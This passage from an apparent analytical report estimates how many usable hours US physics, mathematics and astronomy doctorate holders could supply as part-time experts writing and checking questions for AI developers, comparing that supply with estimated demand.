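A first guess at their usable hours might assume that 10% of the employed physicists take part, for 5 hours a week and 40 weeks a year, and that 70% of the work is good enough to use:

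H = 43,050 × 0.10 × 5 × 40 × 0.70 = 603,000 hours a year

That is about 300 FTE, or 0.6% of nominal hours. The evidence supports the assumption of 5 hours a week, but the other three assumptions are probably too high.

### How many physicists would take part

Most physicists work outside universities. According to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate*, 14,500 of the 43,050 work in education, 20,150 in for-profit companies and 3,300 for the federal government. Universities are usually more permissive about outside work than other employers, so the two groups need separate rates:

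| Employer | Physicists | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, colleges and schools | 14,500 | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| All others | 28,550 | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Participation share, *p* | 43,050 | 2% | 5% | 15% |

All of these rates are assumptions. The 10% for education is slightly above the share of British academics who consult and near the bottom of the range for American economists. The 25% is the top of the range from the experiments with referee fees. No comparable evidence exists for industrial physicists, so their rates are guesses.

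A job advertisement provides a rough check: a copy of Mercor's *Physics PhD Researchers* on a jobs site shows "349 hired this month" for a role open in 12 countries. If a third of those people were in the United States and hiring continued at that pace all year, Mercor would hire about 1,400 people there, equal to 3.2% of the employed physicists. But the month may have been unusual, some of the recruits probably trained abroad, and other companies hire physicists too.

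Recruiters' requirements also lower *p*. For the same role, Mercor wants people whose undergraduate degree is from the United States, Britain, Canada or Western Europe. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* shows that 20,050 of the employed physicists, or 47%, are naturalised citizens or non-citizens. Many presumably earned their first degrees in countries that Mercor's rule excludes. If the rule excluded a third of all physicists and every buyer applied it, the central estimate of *p* would fall from 5% to 3.3%.

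Visa restrictions matter less because only 2,150 of the employed physicists (5%) are temporary residents of any kind. Mercor cannot take people on H-1B visas or on the extension of practical training for science graduates, but even excluding all temporary residents would only lower *p* from 5.0% to 4.8%.

### Hours, weeks and usable work

Mercor's payments in May 2026 implied an average of 4.2 to 5.2 hours a week for each active contractor, so 5 is a reasonable central value. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* ("A salary of $1,000 an hour: why do people in these jobs fear the future?") summarises a later New York Times report that about 30,000 contractors receive over $4 million a day, at an average of about $105 an hour. That would be 8.9 hours a week each. However, 30,000 is also the number of people Mercor hired in 2025, so the newspaper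 may have combined an old headcount with a recent payment. The high case therefore uses 8 hours.

Advertisements for physicists mention longer weeks. Mercor wanted at least 10 hours a week in *Physics PhD* and 15 to 20 in *Physics Expert (PhD)*. It asked for only 4 to 16 in *Physics Researcher*, which also offered the highest pay, at $125 to $225 an hour. That role would be easier to combine with a full-time job. The payments are better evidence than the advertisements because they reflect the hours people worked, which may be far fewer than the hours they signed up for.

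The first guess of 40 weeks assumes almost continuous work. The Mercor figures imply an average of between 16 and 52 weeks, and the central case uses 30. Gaps between projects are normal. Mercor's *Physics Expert* advertisement stays open whether or not the company has a physics project that week. Mercor expected the project in *Physics Expert (PhD)* to last at least one or two months, so a physicist would need several such projects in a row to reach 30 weeks.

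Physics has some direct evidence for the usable share, *y*. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions written by academics. It attributes 86 failures to errors in the questions or their reference answers, so at most 57% of the questions were sound. Specialists also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a second benchmark, on condensed matter theory, so 40% were right as first written.

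Those shares may be too low for ordinary work. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models got wrong, and models are very likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong. Faulty work can also be worth repairing. The specialists fixed 29 of the 30 faulty condensed matter questions and dropped one. If a repair takes a quarter as long as writing a question, writing and repairing all 50 takes as long as writing 57 and yields 49 usable questions, or 86% of 57. The low, central and high cases therefore use 40%, 60% and 85%.

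### The result for physics

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, doctorate holders | 50,050 | 50,050 | 50,050 | Evidence |
| *a*, share employed | 86% | 86% | 86% | Evidence |
| *p*, participation share | 2% | 5% | 15% | Assumption |
| *h*, hours a week | 3 | 5 | 8 | Evidence for 5 and, more weakly, 8; assumption for 3 |
| *w*, weeks a year | 16 | 30 | 40 | Evidence for 16; assumption for 30 and 40 |
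| *y*, usable share | 40% | 60% | 85% | Evidence for 40% and 60%; assumption for 85% |
| **Result** | | | | |
| Participants | 860 | 2,150 | 6,460 | |
| Paid hours | 41,000 | 323,000 | 2.07 million | |
| Usable hours | 17,000 | 194,000 | 1.76 million | |
| FTE | 8 | 97 | 878 | |
| Share of nominal hours | 0.02% | 0.19% | 1.8% | |

"Evidence" here means that a published figure supports the number, though the figure may describe a different group. The weekly hours, for example, come from all of Mercor's contractors, few of whom are physicists.

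The central result is about a third of the first guess. Most of the reduction comes from halving the participation share, and the rest from the shorter year and lower usable share.

The low and high cases take every input at its extreme. If the errors in the four uncertain inputs were independent and each input's range were equally likely to contain the true value, a range for the result with the same reliability would be about 48,000 to 605,000 usable hours. As in the invented example at the start, a sensible range is wider than this but narrower than the range from the low case to the high case. The first guess of 603,000 is almost at the top of the narrower range.

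### Mathematics and statistics

There are fewer doctorate holders in mathematics and statistics, 44,650, of whom 38,500 are employed. With the inputs of the first guess, they would supply 539,000 usable hours, about 11% less than the physicists. Once participation depends on the employer, they supply more:

| Central case | Physics | Mathematics and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 43,050 | 38,500 |
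| Share of employed in education | 34% | 55% |
| Participation share | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Paid hours | 323,000 | 387,000 |
| Usable hours | 194,000 | 232,000 |
| Usable hours from retirees | 26,000 | 21,000 |
| FTE, including retirees | 110 | 127 |

The rates for each type of employer are the same as for physics, so the whole difference in participation comes from where people work. If mathematicians took part at the physicists' rate of 5%, their usable hours would be 173,000. Visas would reduce the gap a little, since 7.5% of employed mathematicians and statisticians are temporary residents. Excluding temporary residents would leave about 215,000 hours for mathematics, against 184,000 for physics.

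The usable share of 60% also fits mathematics, since 58% of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark needed no change.

### Retirees and people without a job

The retirees in the table are the 5,800 people in physics and 4,750 in mathematics and statistics who were not working at the time of the survey. Across all fields, about 19% of the fully retired spend at least 50 hours a year on professional activity. If a quarter of that active group took on oversight, about 5% of retirees would participate. In physics, that is 290 people, who would supply 26,000 usable hours at the central values for hours, weeks and usable share. If the whole 19% took part and the other inputs were at their high values, retired physicists would supply 300,000 usable hours.

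Other retirees have gone back to work. In NCSES's *Retirement status by employment status among doctoral scientists and engineers*, they make up 5.6% of doctorate holders in mathematics and statistics and 6.0% in the physical sciences. If the share in physics is the same as in the physical sciences as a whole, that is about 3,000 people, but the 43,050 already includes them.

The 550 unemployed physicists could supply almost as many usable hours as the 5,800 retirees because they each have more time. If one in five worked 20 hours a week for 16 weeks, they would add 21,000.

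### Checks against other outside work

American faculty in the 1970s averaged about 1.7 hours of paid consulting a week. At that rate, 43,050 physicists would sell 2.9 million hours to all clients in 40 weeks. In the central case, AI companies would need 323,000 paid hours, or 11% of that total. In the high case, they would need 71%.

Economists today seem to sell only 0.5 to 0.8 hours of outside work a week each. At that rate, the physicists would sell 0.9 to 1.4 million hours a year. The central case would take 23% to 38% of those hours, and the first guess of 861,000 paid hours would take between 63% and all of them. The high case would exceed the total, so physicists would have to do much more outside work than economists do now, rather than just change clients.

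This check is also why the high case does not use 25% participation and 46 weeks. At 8 hours a week, those inputs give 4 million paid hours, which is more than the old consulting rate implies for all clients combined.

A second check compares the estimates with the hours AI companies already buy. The central case is 7.5 paid hours a year per employed physicist. If all 908,700 employed doctorate holders in the survey supplied that much, they would deliver 6.8 million hours a year. AI companies now buy an estimated 3.2 to 8.8 million from specialists across all fields and countries. American-trained doctorate holders are only some of those specialists, so the central case probably exceeds what physicists sell now. That is reasonable for an estimate of what they could supply. Under the first guess, though, the same doctorate holders would supply 18 million hours, at least twice what the whole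 market buys.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the central case of 194,000 usable hours and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Usable hours | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation share | 2% to 15% | 77,000–581,000 | 7.5 |
| Weekly hours | 3 to 8 | 116,000–310,000 | 2.7 |
| Weeks a year | 16 to 40 | 103,000–258,000 | 2.5 |
| Who counts as a physicist | 17,650 to 43,050 people | 79,000–194,000 | 2.4 |
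| Usable share | 40% to 85% | 129,000–274,000 | 2.1 |
| Sampling error in the count | 41,500 to 44,600 people | 187,000–201,000 | 1.1 |

Uncertainty about participation (*p*) affects the result far more than uncertainty about any other input. The high case for physics is 106 times the low case. Measuring *p* exactly would reduce that ratio to 14, while measuring the usable share exactly would reduce it only to 50. This ranking depends on the input ranges, which are partly judgement, but the range for *p* would have to shrink to less than a factor of three before another input mattered more.

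The count of physicists is much more uncertain than its sampling error suggests, because only 17,650 of the 43,050 still work as physical scientists.

### The participation share that would meet demand

The previous section estimated demand across many fields. The low case assumed 20 fields, so each needs 10,500 paid hours a year from all five developers combined. The middle and high cases assumed 100 fields, so each needs 120,000 hours in the middle case and 600,000 in the high case. Current purchases, and the three to four times as much that Foody claims laboratories want, can also be divided by 100, although real purchases are surely spread less evenly across fields.

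Demand here is measured in paid hours, so supply is too. Each participant in the central case supplies 5 × 30 = 150 paid hours. Dividing demand by 150 gives the number of participants needed, and dividing that number by the number of employed people gives the break-even participation share.

| Demand in one field | Paid hours a year | Break-even *p*, physics | Break-even *p*, mathematics and statistics |
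|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 10,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Current purchases | 32,000–88,000 | 0.5–1.4% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Middle case | 120,000 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Foody's ratio | 100,000–350,000 | 1.5–5.4% | 1.7–6.1% |
| High case | 600,000 | 9.3% | 10.4% |

At the central participation shares of 5% and 6.7%, both fields could supply more than twice the hours needed in the middle case. Physics falls just short of the top of Foody's range, and mathematics just exceeds it. In the high case, physicists would supply 54% of the hours needed and mathematicians 64%.

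The low case of 10,500 hours is realistic for simple questions. Weinberg and Hornstein describe work for OpenAI in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions, spending about two hours on each. At that pace, 5,000 such questions would take 10,000 hours.

The break-even share rises quickly if participants work less. At 3 hours a week for 16 weeks, each supplies 48 hours, so meeting the middle case in physics takes 5.8% participation and meeting the high case takes 29%. A developer that can't recruit more physicists might therefore close the gap by giving its current ones steadier work.

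The comparison leaves out some supply, because developers can also hire physicists abroad and those with foreign doctorates. It also leaves out demand from companies other than AI laboratories. Foody writes that both groups draw on the same network of experts, and Mercor is trying to sell more to the other companies. An hour that a physicist spends testing a bank's software agent is unavailable to a laboratory.

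### Why a surplus in one field does not help another

In the central case, physicists supply 203,000 more paid hours than the middle demand requires. Astronomy is a much smaller field, with 6,450 employed doctorate holders, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists astronomers among the experts Mercor looks for. The same rates by employer give astronomers a participation share of 6.1%. If developers wanted as much work in astronomy as in physics, the three fields would compare as follows:

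| Field | Paid hours supplied | Paid hours needed | Share of need supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 323,000 | 120,000 | 269% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 387,000 | 120,000 | 322% |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 59,000 | 120,000 | 49% |
| Total | 769,000 | 360,000 | 214% |

The total is more than twice the hours needed, but astronomy is still 61,000 hours short. Astronomers would need a participation share of 12.4% to fill that gap themselves.

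Some physicists could help with the easier questions, but the harder the work, the fewer hours specialists from other fields can contribute. A physicist can probably check a calculation of a planet's orbit as well as an astronomer can, but would be much less reliable at judging whether a faint spectral line comes from a galaxy or from the telescope. A number theorist would be little help with either.

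Demand can also shift between fields faster than specialists can change fields. Al Bayan reports that projects in a specialty start to shrink once the model has learned the skill well enough. If physics projects shrink next year and pharmacology projects expand, the physicists will have free hours but won't be qualified for the pharmacology work.

### Narrow specialties

The same problem exists within physics. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents a benchmark of research problems written by physicists in their own areas. A full problem took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average. Researchers in closely related areas reviewed each problem, and other physicists checked the algebra. At 40 hours each, producing 1,000 such problems a year for each of five developers would take 200,000 paid hours a year.

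All employed physicists together could supply that with 3.1% participation, but many of them no longer do research. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* also counts people by the two activities that take up most of their working week. The break-even share rises as the group narrows, assuming that problems in mathematics take as long as those in physics:

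| Who can do the work | Physicists | Break-even *p* | Mathematicians and statisticians | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employed | 43,050 | 3.1% | 38,500 | 3.5% |
| R&D is a main or second activity | 27,500 | 4.8% | 22,900 | 5.8% |
| Basic research is a main or second activity | 10,100 | 13.2% | 10,650 | 12.5% |

Many basic researchers work at universities, so 10% might be a fair central estimate of the share who would participate. At that rate, they would supply about three-quarters of the hours needed in physics and four-fifths in mathematics. The comfortable surplus in each field becomes a moderate shortage because the work is harder and fewer people can do it.

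Even that assumes any basic researcher can work on any problem. Suppose a specialty has 500 employed researchers in the country, and each of five developers wants 100 research problems in it a year. At 40 hours each, those 500 problems would take 20,000 hours. If each participant worked 150 hours a year, 27% of the researchers would have to take part. If only 5% did, those 25 people would supply 3,750 hours, enough for 94 problems, or about 19 per developer. If each developer wanted 1,000 problems, the specialty could not supply them even if every researcher took part.

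Reviewing is harder to arrange in such a small group. If each of the 25 participants worked for only one developer, each developer would have five people to write the problems and check one another's work. Groups in existing projects are already this small. The 45 scientists who wrote research questions for *FrontierScience* covered at least 20 specialties, an average of about two people per specialty.

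A developer could instead hire a few specialists full time. Ten people working 2,000 hours a year would supply the same 20,000 hours as 133 part-time contractors working 150 hours each. Those ten are only 2% of the specialty, but each would have to leave a research job.
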